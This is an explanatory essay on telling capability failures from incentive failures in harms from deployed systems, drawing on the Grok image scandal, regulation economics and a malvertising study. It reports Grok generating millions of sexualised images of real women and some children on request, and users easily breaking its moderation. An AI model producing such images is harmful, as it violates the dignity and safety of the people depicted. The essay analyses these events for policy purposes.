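# Could Not or Would Not: Telling Capability Failures from Incentive Failures in Deployed AI Harms

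## What the question asks

When an AI system in public use harms people, there are broadly two reasons its developer might not have prevented the harm. The developer may have been unable to, because nobody yet knew how to make the system behave safely. Or it may have been able to but had too little reason to, because prevention would have taken money or time or driven away users, while the harm fell mostly on other people. Researchers in the economics of computer security have studied this distinction since about 2000 in bank fraud, viruses and unsafe software, and regulators and courts now face it with AI. The distinction is hard to draw from outside the company, and both causes can contribute to a single harm.

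### One harm, two explanations

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the start of 2026 also owned the social network X. In the last days of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children: to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis, pose them sexually. Grok posted the results where anyone could see them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader definition and arrived at about three million, some 23,000 of them showing children. (The figure for children is an extrapolation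 from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth either way.)

Musk gave a "could not" explanation. He said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, and "if that happens, we fix the bug immediately." This explanation has some merit. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS News Hour that effective safeguards are really difficult to build, because users find creative ways round them even when a platform acts in good faith. She also described a legal obstacle to red-teaming, in which developers attack a model as a malicious user would to find its weaknesses. The law makes no exception for tests that might produce illegal imagery. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making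 explicit images*, when Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, several quickly did.

The other explanation comes largely from former employees. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen of them. The investigation reports that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material during a push for popularity, in which Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", and that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that, from the spring of 2025, Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to "undress" someone. That is one person's estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the talk of hacking, since users whose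 requests succeed nine times in ten don't need a trick. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, and Grok's daily downloads rose 72 percent over the same weeks of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, concludes that xAI removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

Musk had an obvious interest in his version, and some of the former employees spoke anonymously. Pfefferkorn said she could not see Grok's internal safety systems, and nearly everyone who has to judge the case is in the same position. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026. By mid-October it had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*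 (2026).

### The terms

A *capability failure* is a harm that the developer could not have prevented with the methods available at the time, except by withholding the product. For example, every known filter might let through one cleverly worded request in a thousand, and someone finds a wording that works. An *incentive failure* is a harm that the developer could have prevented but did not, because preventing it would have cost the developer more than the harm did. For example, a company might leave off a good enough filter because it would annoy paying users.

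In the second definition, "cost it" refers only to the developer's own losses, so a harm that costs strangers ten million dollars may count as zero. Read literally, the definition also covers cases where the developer skipped a precaution that would have cost more than the whole loss it prevented, and it seems odd to call that a failure. The cases worth arguing about are those where the developer skipped a precaution it would have taken if it had borne the whole loss.

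A *release decision* is a company's choice to offer, limit or withdraw a product, for example by restricting image editing to paying customers. An *outside observer*, such as Pfefferkorn in the Grok case, is a regulator, court, researcher, journalist or user without routine access to the company's records.

Four more terms come from economics and law. An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choice produced it. When a stranger feeds a woman's photograph to Grok, for example, she may bear the cost without having an account on X. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of an externality, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

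*Moral hazard* is carelessness that arises when somebody else will bear the loss. Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British bank staff who knew nobody would take customers' complaints of card fraud seriously "became lazy and careless".

*Asymmetric information* means that one side of a deal knows something important that the other side cannot check. The standard illustration is the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. If 100 good cars worth $3,000 each are on sale beside 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot see how secure a product is, so they do not pay extra for security and vendors do not spend on it. Anderson and Moore add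 that in many cases the vendor does not know how secure its product is either, so an outside observer who assumes that the company must know will sometimes be wrong.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a harm, and legislators can shift it from one party to another. Some laws on digital signatures, for instance, shifted the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the customer whose name was on the document. Musk's response to the Grok images similarly put the burden on users. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", a statement that does not mention xAI.

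### Anderson's thesis

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, is the classic statement of the incentive view. Anderson argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical flaws. Most of his colleagues at the time treated it as a technical problem that better firewalls, access controls and formal proofs would eventually solve. He expected trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers if the protection fails.

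Anderson's cases range from cash machines, where patterns of fraud depended on who was liable for it, to medical payment systems, which insurers pay for and which fail to protect patients' privacy when insurers want the data. The clearest is the wave of attacks in early 2000, when many hijacked computers flooded high-profile websites with more traffic than they could handle. Following the economist Hal Varian, Anderson wrote that a computer user might happily spend $100 on software to protect himself but would hardly spend $1 to stop his machine from attacking Amazon. The protective software existed, but the people who could have installed it were not the ones harmed by the attacks.

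Anderson did not count security failures and sort them by cause, and neither did he and Moore when they wrote five years later that bad incentives cause failure "at least as often" as bad design. Their evidence is a set of well-chosen cases. These are a good reason to ask who bears the loss whenever a system fails, but they give no base rate to apply to the next failure. Failure is likely when the party protecting a system is not the party harmed, but it does not follow that the protector could have prevented any particular failure, because a company that bears none of the loss may also be facing a problem that nobody can solve.

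Anderson knew this, and the same paper contains a bleak argument about technical limits. He imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for ten million hours a year and finds 100,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 10 percent. (Anderson seems to be off by a factor of ten here. On his own assumptions, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs and the chance is about 1 percent, which strengthens his point.) Brian can do ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and still lose, because he has to find every bug and Paddy needs only one. Changing who pays would not alter that arithmetic, although it might alter how many bugs the vendor ships.

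*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that reducing the harms of AI depends on both technical feasibility and the incentives of the firms involved. In its game-theoretic model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it, and the strength of the incentive to invest in safety varies along this chain. The supplier may invest too little because the product firms capture part of the benefit, while competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

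### Two cases that blur the division

A company may be unable to prevent a harm because it earlier chose not to spend money on preventing it. X caught child sexual abuse material mainly by matching images against a database of known illegal ones, so on 1 January its moderators could not have caught images that Grok had just generated that way. But Siddiqui and colleagues also report that xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when rivals had dozens, and that after the scandal the company advertised for staff to build detectors for abusive content. Users had complained about the undressing requests long before the scandal. One post on the subject in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views, so xAI almost certainly knew about the problem from then on and had about six months to act.

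Whether a developer "could not" have prevented a harm depends on the date considered. The claim may be true of the night the harm happened but false of the previous summer. "Methods available at the time" therefore has to include both what the developer had installed and what it could have had in place if it had started work when it learned of the danger. Otherwise a company could make any incentive failure count as a capability failure by neglecting the problem for long enough.

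It is hard to decide how far back to trace the causes of a failure. Sometimes the whole industry lacks a method because no firm had reason to pay for the research. Anderson gives an example from operating systems. Engineers had understood since the early 1970s that they could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find its bugs, but he expected no such system soon, because it would make applications harder to write and vendors needed to please application developers. A firm in that position may have nothing to deploy, even though the gap has a commercial cause. Almost any inability is partly due to money that nobody spent, so an observer who traces causes back far enough will find no capability failures. A workable limit is to consider only the developer's own choices after it had warning. The rest of the industry's failure to invent a method is a matter for research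 policy, and it would be harsh to blame one company for it.

Release decisions blur the line in a different way, since a company that cannot fix a product can still withhold it. On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to users who paid for certain premium features, which required no improvement in filtering. Conger and colleagues found that the number of images then fell significantly. Nothing had forced xAI to merge its editing tools into X in December, which let every account holder alter pictures. If Musk was right that no filter could withstand determined users, that would explain why the filter failed, but not why the company gave the tool to everyone on X, or why Grok's own app and website kept producing sexual images in private after X had tightened its rules.

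Whether releasing an imperfect product is an incentive failure depends on whether the release was worth its harms once everyone's gains and losses are counted. Not selling a product would prevent any harm from it, which is why the definition of a capability failure sets withholding aside. Withholding also has downsides, which fall partly on users who would have done nothing wrong. A developer deciding for itself will tend to count only its own gains and losses, and Anderson's account of software markets shows how far its interests can diverge from everyone's. He wrote that where the first firm to win customers tends to keep them, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational behaviour, and he declined to attribute it to a moral failing in Bill Gates. The same harm can therefore involve both a capability failure in the filter and an incentive failure in the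 decision to launch.

### Why the answer matters

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. If nobody knows how to prevent a harm, it helps to research methods and to hold back release until they exist. If the developer knew how and did not bother, more research will only add to the methods it already leaves unused, and the remedy is to change who pays for the harm. Varian proposed this second kind of remedy for the flooding attacks. He wanted the operators of the networks that the traffic came from to bear the cost, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

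Moore and Anderson (2012), in *Internet Security*, argue that online crime has no purely technical solution, so the law must allocate liability to give those who can fix problems a reason to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to AI and concludes that when the externality is large and outsiders can see little, disclosure alone will not restore that incentive, so liability rules must.

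Mistaking either kind of failure for the other does harm. A legislature that takes an incentive failure for a capability failure will fund research and wait, while the harm continues and the company keeps profiting from it. A legislature that makes the opposite mistake will penalise a developer for lacking a fix that does not exist. The penalty may still do some good by making the developer think harder about release, but it cannot produce a fix on demand, and it may force a product off the market whose benefits outweighed its harms.

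European policy on Grok already depends on whether the harm came from a capability failure or an incentive failure. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, while the European Commission was still investigating X under an older law, the Digital Services Act. That act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle points out that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, Europe had a suitable rule and had not enforced it, and she doubts that adding another is the best way forward. Pfefferkorn's proposal addresses capability failures. She wants a legal safe harbour so that developers can test image models for illegal output without fear of prosecution. This would remove a real obstacle for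 a company that was trying to find its model's weaknesses, but would do little about a company that had decided not to test for them.

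## Why the harm alone does not reveal the cause

An outside observer usually learns the size of the harm first, such as the number of images, frauds or people hurt. That size depends on both what the developer was able to do and what it had reason to do, so the observer cannot tell from it alone which was lacking. A simple model of the developer's choice makes the problem precise and shows what further evidence would help.

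### The developer's choice

A *precaution* is any costly step that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as a filter, a team of testers or a slower launch. Let x be the amount a developer spends on precaution, and H(x) the harm that people can then expect, both in dollars. The developer pays for only a fraction s of that harm, through damages, fines and lost custom. This fraction is the *share of loss borne*. If victims recovered their full losses in one case out of twenty, and the company suffered in no other way, s would be 0.05. A developer that cares only about its own money chooses x to minimise

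x + s·H(x).

Society bears the whole harm, whoever pays for it, so the best choice for society minimises x + H(x). The developer minimises the same sum when s = 1.

A developer that can raise x a little at a time stops when the next dollar of precaution saves it one dollar. Because it bears only the fraction s of any harm, it stops when that dollar prevents 1/s dollars of harm. At s = 0.05, it skips every precaution that prevents less than twenty dollars of harm per dollar spent.

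Precautions are often all-or-nothing, though. Suppose developers A and B each have a product that will do 100 million dollars of expected harm if they do nothing. A can install a fix for 10 million that cuts the harm to 20 million. B's best fix also costs 10 million but cuts the harm only to 95 million. At s = 0.05, doing nothing costs each developer 5 million, while acting would cost A 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11 million and B 10 + 0.05 × 95 = 14.75 million. Neither acts, and the observer sees a harm of 100 million in both cases.

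If s rises to 0.2, doing nothing costs each developer 20 million. Acting costs A 10 + 4 = 14 million, so A installs the fix and the harm falls to 20 million. Acting would cost B 10 + 19 = 29 million, so B still does nothing. A is indifferent when 100s = 10 + 20s, which gives s = 0.125. This threshold is the cost of the fix divided by the harm it prevents. For B it is 10/5 = 2, so B would not act even if it bore the entire loss. Nor would the fix benefit society, since it costs 10 million and prevents only 5 million in harm.

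A's inaction at s = 0.05 is therefore an incentive failure, and society loses 100 million when it could have lost 30 million. B's inaction is a capability failure for practical purposes, because no known method would prevent 95 million of the harm, and preventing the other 5 million would cost more than it saves.

*Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) applies a similar formula to a software vendor that pays for its security work, its own losses from an attack (such as damage to its reputation) and some share of its users' losses. Because the vendor bears its own losses, s can be well above zero even where no court ever awards damages. Lam also finds that making the vendor pay for all the users' damage does not produce the ideal result if users must take precautions too. The vendor then spends too much on finding bugs after release and too little on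 preventing attacks, because it ignores the trouble that users go to when it announces a bug. The problem disappears if the vendor pays for that trouble as well, so s = 1 remains the right benchmark as long as "harm" includes what people spend on protecting themselves.

### Developers with no fix today

Developer C has no fix today but could develop one for 30 million dollars over two years. Suppose the finished fix would work as well as A's, cutting the harm from 100 million to 20 million. If we count only the harm that comes after the fix is ready, C starts work if s is above 30/80 = 0.375. C would start at a lower share if the fix kept preventing harm for many years. Even if C starts work, no change would be visible for two years.

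Developer D has no fix and no prospect of one, but it could withdraw the product. Suppose D's x, the profit lost by withdrawing, is 40 million. Withdrawal would reduce the harm to zero, so D withdraws the product if s is above 0.4.

| Developer | What it can do | Acts when s is above | Harm at s = 0.05 | Harm at s = 0.2 | Harm at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Install a 10 million fix | 0.125 | 100 million | 20 million | 20 million |
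| B | Install a 10 million fix that barely works | 2 (never) | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| C | Develop a fix for 30 million in two years | 0.375 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million, then 20 million after two years |
| D | Withdraw the product, losing 40 million | 0.4 | 100 million | 100 million | None |

At s = 0.05 the four are indistinguishable. At s = 0.2 only A stands out.

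Setting s to 1, so that D bears the whole loss, is not always right. D would then withdraw the product, because the 100 million loss exceeds its own 40 million profit. If the product is worth 30 million to its users on top of that profit, society is better off without it, since it gains 70 million and loses 100 million. But if the product is worth 80 million to users, society gains 120 million and should keep it.

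C has a further reason to wait. Some rules require firms to invest long before the rules take effect. Kleit (1988) points out in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* that enforcing such a rule can be very costly to society if a firm has not invested by then. If C has waited, it can truthfully report at the deadline that it has no fix. The regulator must then either waive the rule or force a possibly useful product off the market. If C expects a waiver, it has less reason to start working on a fix.

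### One observation, two unknowns

Economists met this problem earlier, in the regulation of monopolies. A water company may blame its high costs on old pipes. Its regulator can check the bills, but not whether better managers would have run up smaller ones. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, built the model that economists still use for this situation. Stripped down, it is

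C = β − e,

where C is the firm's cost, β is its type (the cost it would have if its managers made no effort to save) and e is the effort they make. The firm knows β and e, while the regulator sees only C. A cost of 80 may come from a firm with β = 120 whose managers work very hard, or from one with β = 85 whose managers hardly try.

Economists call an unknown like β *hidden information* and one like e *hidden action*. In *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) describe the regulated firm as an "informational monopoly" because it earns money from what it alone knows. The amount a company spends does not reveal the cause of a harm either. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore report that the British banks whose staff grew careless about card fraud spent more on security than American banks and still suffered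 more fraud.

Laffont and Tirole's model applies loosely to AI if harm replaces cost. In their model, a unit of effort lowers cost by the same amount in every firm, but firms differ in their starting cost. A and B start with the same level of harm but differ in how much 10 million dollars would reduce it. In both cases, the observer has one equation with two unknowns.

The same difficulty arises in statistical work on real firms. *Stochastic Frontiers and Asymmetric Information Models*, a study of public transport in French cities, starts from a standard output equation in which one inefficiency term covers both productive ability and managerial effort. To separate the two, the study adds the regulatory constraints the operators faced. An observer of AI companies similarly needs an independent idea of s.

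A regulator with money to spend can do better by offering the firm a choice of contracts than by only watching it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) describes Laffont and Tirole's solution, in which the firm announces the cost it expects and receives a lump sum, and the regulator pays some fraction of any overrun. Managers have no reason to save anything if that fraction is 100 percent, but if it is zero, the firm keeps every dollar it saves and makes the full effort. Out of self-interest, the most efficient firm chooses the contract with no help for overruns and less efficient firms choose contracts that share them, so each firm's choice reveals how efficient it is.

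Suppose that at s = 0.05 a government offers A and B a grant of 26 million dollars each if they agree to bear all of the harm from now on. A developer that refuses carries on as before. A accepts because, with the grant, it can install the fix and end up 4 million down (26 − 10 − 20), rather than 5 million down if it refuses. B refuses because accepting would leave it 74 million down. The government has now learned which developer has a good fix, but it had to pay A 26 million to find out. If it had already known, it could have ordered A to install the fix. Economists call the extra profit that a firm makes from its secret an *information rent*.

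A regulator can also pay to learn β, the firm's type, directly. In *When is Knowledge Acquisition Socially Beneficial in the Laffont–Tirole Regulatory Framework?*, Zimper and Molefinyane (2021) let the regulator hire an expert whose knowledge of β is better but still imperfect. Both the gain from this knowledge and the cost of acquiring it rise with the economic damage that taxes do, so the expert is not always worth the fee. Journalists and researchers can't offer contracts or tax anyone, so they have to look for situations that reveal some of the same information.

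### Comparison with similar firms

In a *yardstick comparison*, we judge what one company could achieve by what similar companies do achieve. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, turned this into a method of regulation in which the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. A hospital paid according to its own costs has little reason to cut them, since each dollar it saves lowers its income, but a hospital paid according to other hospitals' costs keeps whatever it saves. In Shleifer's model, every firm then chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. His real-world example is Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, which adopted a similar scheme by paying hospitals a rate for each group of diagnoses.

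For an observer, the attraction of a yardstick is that it can remove one of the unknowns. Take two firms and subtract:

C₁ − C₂ = (β₁ − β₂) − (e₁ − e₂).

If the firms are of the same type, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference in cost comes from effort. Suppose a twin of A, with the same methods and the same kind of users, reports a harm of 20 million while A reports 100 million. A can no longer blame the difficulty of the problem. Shleifer extended the method to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, but differences the regulator cannot observe still put β back into the equation.

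Those differences may not be random, either. The Academy cites research in which telephone companies under price caps, which let them keep any savings, charged less and earned more than companies whose regulators reimbursed their costs. Incentives surely explain part of this gap, but some of it may have existed beforehand, because theory predicts that the more efficient companies will choose price caps where they can.

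A more serious weakness, for AI, is that the comparison measures effort only relative to other firms. If every developer in an industry bears 5 percent of the loss, A and all its twins will leave the harm at 100 million, and an observer who compares them may conclude that nobody can do better. The comparison is therefore most useful when at least one company bears a larger share of the loss than the others, or has some other reason to try harder. Developers can all leave the harm in place without colluding, but they may also collude. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) studies when firms would do so. In its model, two identical firms interact repeatedly, and collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth.

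### Why a company may hide its ability

Regulation usually goes on for years, and what a firm achieves this year affects what the regulator demands next year. In centrally planned economies, planners revised a firm's incentives based on its performance, so firms produced less than they could to avoid tougher terms later. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes this behavior, known as the *ratchet effect*. Workers on piece rates behave similarly if they expect management to cut the rate for anyone who earns a lot.

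*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows how hard the effect is to eliminate. In its model, a regulator deals with a firm for two periods and cannot promise to ignore in the second what it learned in the first. One reason given is that a government cannot bind its successors. A firm that fully reveals its type in the first period will face second-period terms that leave it no extra profit. If it instead imitates a slightly less efficient firm, it loses very little in the first period, because it moves only slightly away from its most profitable choice. Halving the size of the pretence cuts the first-period loss to about a quarter, but cuts the second-period gain only to a half. A small enough pretence is therefore always profitable, and no first-period scheme can induce every type of firm to reveal itself.

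The same reasoning applies to developer A. At s = 0.2, installing the fix saves A 6 million dollars this year, because its costs are 14 million with the fix and 20 million without it. Suppose A expects that, once it has shown it can reduce the harm to 20 million, the regulator will demand a reduction to 10 million next year. If meeting that demand would cost A more than 6 million extra, and A cares about next year as much as this one, A does better to leave the harm at 100 million and let the regulator mistake it for B.

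Regulators can weaken the ratchet by tying a firm's targets to its rivals' results, or by promising to review the targets only rarely. The second remedy implies, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, that a regulator may do better to learn less if it cannot keep from acting on what it learns. It is hard to say how strongly the ratchet affects AI developers, because the theory assumes a regulator able to take away the gains from an improvement. A company that faces a weak regulator has less to fear from showing what it can do, and may even want to show customers that its product is safe.

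### How far a piece of evidence should move an observer

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the developer could have prevented the harm ÷ its probability if the developer could not).

Suppose an observer is studying an unfamiliar developer and thinks it equally likely to resemble A, which has a good fix, or B, which does not. The observer knows that s is 0.05 and sees a harm of 100 million dollars. Both kinds of developer would certainly produce that result, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds remain even, and the observer learns nothing about the cause.

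A developer's statement that the problem is very hard also has a ratio close to 1. In Laffont and Tirole's later model of regulators who collude with the firms they oversee, a firm does not mind if the regulator reveals that the firm's task is difficult, but will pay to conceal that it is easy. A and B would both be glad to tell the public about the difficulties. One would expect remarks like Musk's about "adversarial hacking" of Grok in either case.

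Suppose that a new law raises s to 0.2 and the observer waits a year. A developer like A would probably reduce the harm within that time, but it might be slow or hide its ability, so we assume a probability of 0.7. A developer like B cannot improve much, but its harm might fall anyway, perhaps because attackers moved on to something else, so we assume a probability of 0.05. If the harm falls, the ratio is 0.7/0.05 = 14, and an observer who started at 50 percent should now be 93 percent confident that the developer resembles A. If the harm does not fall, the ratio is 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32, and that confidence drops to 24 percent. An observer who started with 10 percent confidence that the developer had a good fix would rise to 61 percent if the harm fell.

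These probabilities are invented, and real cases seldom supply good ones, but they show which quantities matter. If the observer sees only an even chance that the law raised the developer's share above A's threshold, a year without improvement lowers the probability of A only from 50 percent to 40 percent, because an A still below the threshold would behave just like B. An improvement still raises it to 88 percent.

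Companies can fake inability far more easily than ability. As Laffont and Tirole observe, an efficient firm can always match the costs of a less efficient one by working less. The less efficient firm would have to work harder to match the efficient one, and often it cannot. So if a company quickly improves through its own actions, that proves it was able to improve.

A lack of improvement proves much less. The developer may be like B and have nothing worth installing. The push may also have been too small. If s doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, doing nothing costs A 10 million dollars and acting costs it 12 million, so A still does nothing. An observer who saw fines double while the harm stayed the same could easily mistake A for B. Or the observer may not have waited long enough, because a developer like C will show no result for two years, however hard it works. Before treating a lack of improvement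 as evidence of inability, an observer needs to know roughly how large the push was and how long a fix would take.

Even an improvement can be ambiguous evidence of what D was able to do. If D withdraws its product, the harm stops at once, but this proves only that D could withhold the product. X took a step of this kind in January when it restricted Grok's image generation to paying users, and the fall in images that followed is little evidence of whether xAI could build a better filter. The speed of a fix also matters, because one that appears within a week of a new penalty was probably available before, whereas one that appears after two years may not have existed when the harm occurred.

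An improvement also does not prove that the developer should have acted earlier. Suppose a regulator fined B three times the harm its product did. B would then spend 10 million dollars on its poor fix to avoid 15 million in fines, and the harm would fall from 100 million to 95 million. The fix would cost twice what the reduction in harm was worth. An observer therefore has to know both what the fix cost and how much harm it prevented before calling the earlier inaction an incentive failure worth correcting.

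## Malware delivered through advertising networks

*Malvertising* is the spread of malware through online advertisements. Outside observers have unusually good evidence about it because criminals use many different advertising companies, and researchers can collect the malicious ads with a web crawler without anyone's permission. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers, companies and senators argued over whether the advertising companies could have stopped more of it, and the argument continues.

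### From a page request to an infection

When someone opens a news site, code in the page makes the browser request an advertisement from an ad network or exchange. These companies match websites that have space to sell with advertisers who want it, often by auction while the page loads. The winning bidder may be another network, which then auctions the space again. The last buyer's server often sends the advertisement straight to the browser, so the companies in between may never handle the file.

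An advertisement can contain code. Malicious code may exploit a flaw in the browser, or in an add-on such as Java, and install malware without a click. It may instead send the visitor to a fake virus warning designed to trick them into installing the malware themselves.

*Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) traced one such chain from the summer of 2011. It began at a popular games site and passed through Google's ad service and its exchange, DoubleClick, to a network at adsloader.com. Criminals had set up this network under a name one letter different from a legitimate company's. It supplied a picture and a hidden frame, which led through another site to a fake virus scanner. Google could have broken the chain by refusing to sell to adsloader.com, but other parties could also have run checks.

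| Party | Check it could make | What it loses if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Choose networks carefully; confine the advertisement so that it cannot redirect the page | Readers' trust and perhaps some income |
| First exchange | Vet buyers; scan advertisements before and after approval | Some trust, mainly if it also runs well-known sites |
| Reseller | The same | Little, unless other networks stop dealing with it |
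| Browser maker | Warn users about known malicious sites | Some users |
| Visitor | Update software; block advertisements | Money, files or control of the computer |

### Responsibility divided along the chain

*Online Advertising and Hidden Hazards to Consumer Security and Data Privacy* (2014) records a hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, held after almost a year of investigation. Senator John McCain, who led the inquiry, said that an advertisement routinely went through five or six companies, which made it easier for each to disclaim responsibility. In June 2012, for example, Major League Baseball's website showed 300,000 people a malicious advertisement for luxury watches, and afterwards it was still unclear which company had delivered the malware.

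McCain complained that consumers were least able to take precautions but bore most of the cost. He asked Alex Stamos, Yahoo's head of information security, whether Yahoo would reimburse a user who lost their bank account through a malicious ad. Stamos replied that the criminals were liable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought cases against online advertising companies, but McCain said they all concerned specific misrepresentations, not a failure to meet a general standard of security. A network that made no promises about security therefore presumably faced little risk of an FTC case.

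When several firms share responsibility, they may all skip a precaution that a single firm would take. In the earlier example, when Developer A bore 20 percent of the loss, it installed a fix that cost 10 million dollars and prevented 80 million in harm. Suppose five networks in a chain share that 20 percent equally, and any one of them could install the same fix for all. Each would bear 4 percent of the loss and save only 3.2 million from the fix, so none would buy it alone. Together they would save 16 million, so they would all gain by splitting the bill, but they would have to agree to do so.

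Advertising companies cooperated to some extent. Stamos and George Salem, who led Google's work against malvertising, testified that their companies exchanged information about threats. But Craig Spiezle of the Online Trust Alliance, a nonprofit with funding from security and technology companies, said that sharing was poor across the industry, so when one network shut a criminal down, the criminal moved to the next. One joint effort, the Ads Integrity Alliance, had disbanded that January. According to Spiezle, its members wanted to put their resources into defending industry practices to policymakers.

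Senator Ron Johnson argued the opposite, that Google and Yahoo already had enormous financial reasons to police their advertisements, and Spiezle agreed when Johnson pressed him. Salem pointed out that Google's users were "one click away" from a competitor. This argument is fair for companies with famous sites of their own, but it is much weaker for a reseller in the middle of the chain, because visitors have never heard of the reseller and cannot tell that it supplied the advertisement.

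### A crawl of 673,596 advertisements

Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014), in *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, measured how advertising networks differed. Their crawler visited more than 40,000 websites every day for three months and reloaded each page five times to get new advertisements. Some sites came from popularity rankings, and others from an antivirus company's list of pages that had behaved maliciously before. The crawler collected 673,596 unique advertisements.

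The researchers ran the advertisements' code in an emulated browser and watched for signs of an attack. If an advertisement tried to install software, they sent the software to VirusTotal, which scanned it with 51 antivirus products. They also looked up the domains that served the advertisements on 49 blacklists, and counted a domain as malicious only if more than five lists included it. Together, these methods flagged 6,601 incidents, or about 1 percent of the advertisements. This figure doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk, because the researchers included sites with a bad history and counted each distinct advertisement once, however many people saw it.

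More than a third of the advertisements on some networks were malicious, while the researchers detected none on others. They concluded that the bad networks "probably" had deficient filters. That is plausible, but the data also fit several other explanations.

Chance may explain some of the differences between networks. The worst networks tended to be small, so a rate of one-third may be based on only a few advertisements. A network can also appear clean by luck, since a crawler that collects 100 of the network's advertisements has a 37 percent chance of finding no malicious ones even if 1 percent of them are malicious.

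Criminals also choose where to advertise. Suppose that one network's filter misses 10 percent of malicious advertisements and another's misses 20 percent. If criminals submit 100 to each, 10 get through at the first and 20 at the second. If they learn which filter is weaker and submit all 200 there, 40 get through at the second network and none at the first. The second filter's miss rate is only twice as high, but an observer would see one network with a serious problem and another with none. Zarras and colleagues describe some networks as "preferred by cyber-criminals".

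Some networks may have been criminal fronts like adsloader.com. A high rate of malicious advertisements at such a network is not a filtering failure, and the question is why other companies sold space to it. Zarras and colleagues found that some malicious advertisements had gone through as many as 30 auctions, while harmless ones had gone through at most 15. Well-known networks took part in the early auctions of these long chains, but the last auctions typically involved only networks that the study had caught serving malware. However, only 2 percent of the malicious advertisements had gone through more than 15 auctions.

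Even if the filters were deficient, the networks may have been either unable to build better ones or unwilling to pay for them. The best evidence that they were unwilling is that blacklists accounted for 4,794 of the 6,601 incidents, or nearly three-quarters, and checking a domain against a list requires no new technology. However, Zarras and colleagues do not report how long each domain had been listed when its advertisement ran, so some networks may have had no warning. The researchers could also count only what their detectors caught, which favours crude attacks over well-hidden ones. The result therefore suggests that thousands of fairly easy cases got through, but not that most malvertising was easy to catch.

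The websites are harder to excuse. HTML5, the language of modern web pages, has a "sandbox" setting that can stop an advertisement from redirecting the whole page. None of the websites in the crawl used it. The setting would not have stopped every attack, but websites could have added it without the networks' cooperation.

### What the networks were up against

Criminals tried hard to hide, and a filter that catches openly malicious advertisements may miss disguised ones. In the campaign that Li and colleagues traced, adsloader.com attacked only Internet Explorer users and never redirected the same IP address twice, so an inspector who returned found nothing. The next site in the chain sent nothing malicious to addresses at Amazon's data centres, where a scanner might well be running. The criminals rotated 24 ad networks, 16 intermediate sites and 84 fake virus scanners. Google's Safe Browsing,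 which warns users about dangerous sites, caught only 4 of the intermediate sites and 11 of the scanners, and nobody blocked any of the networks.

Vetting advertisers had limits too. Spiezle told the Senate that networks could already verify their advertisers' identities. Salem answered that criminals had posed as companies such as Sears convincingly enough to pass. Neither Salem nor Stamos knew whether his company had adopted the vetting checklist that Spiezle's organisation had published the previous October, so it is hard to judge how close the industry had come to the limits of vetting.

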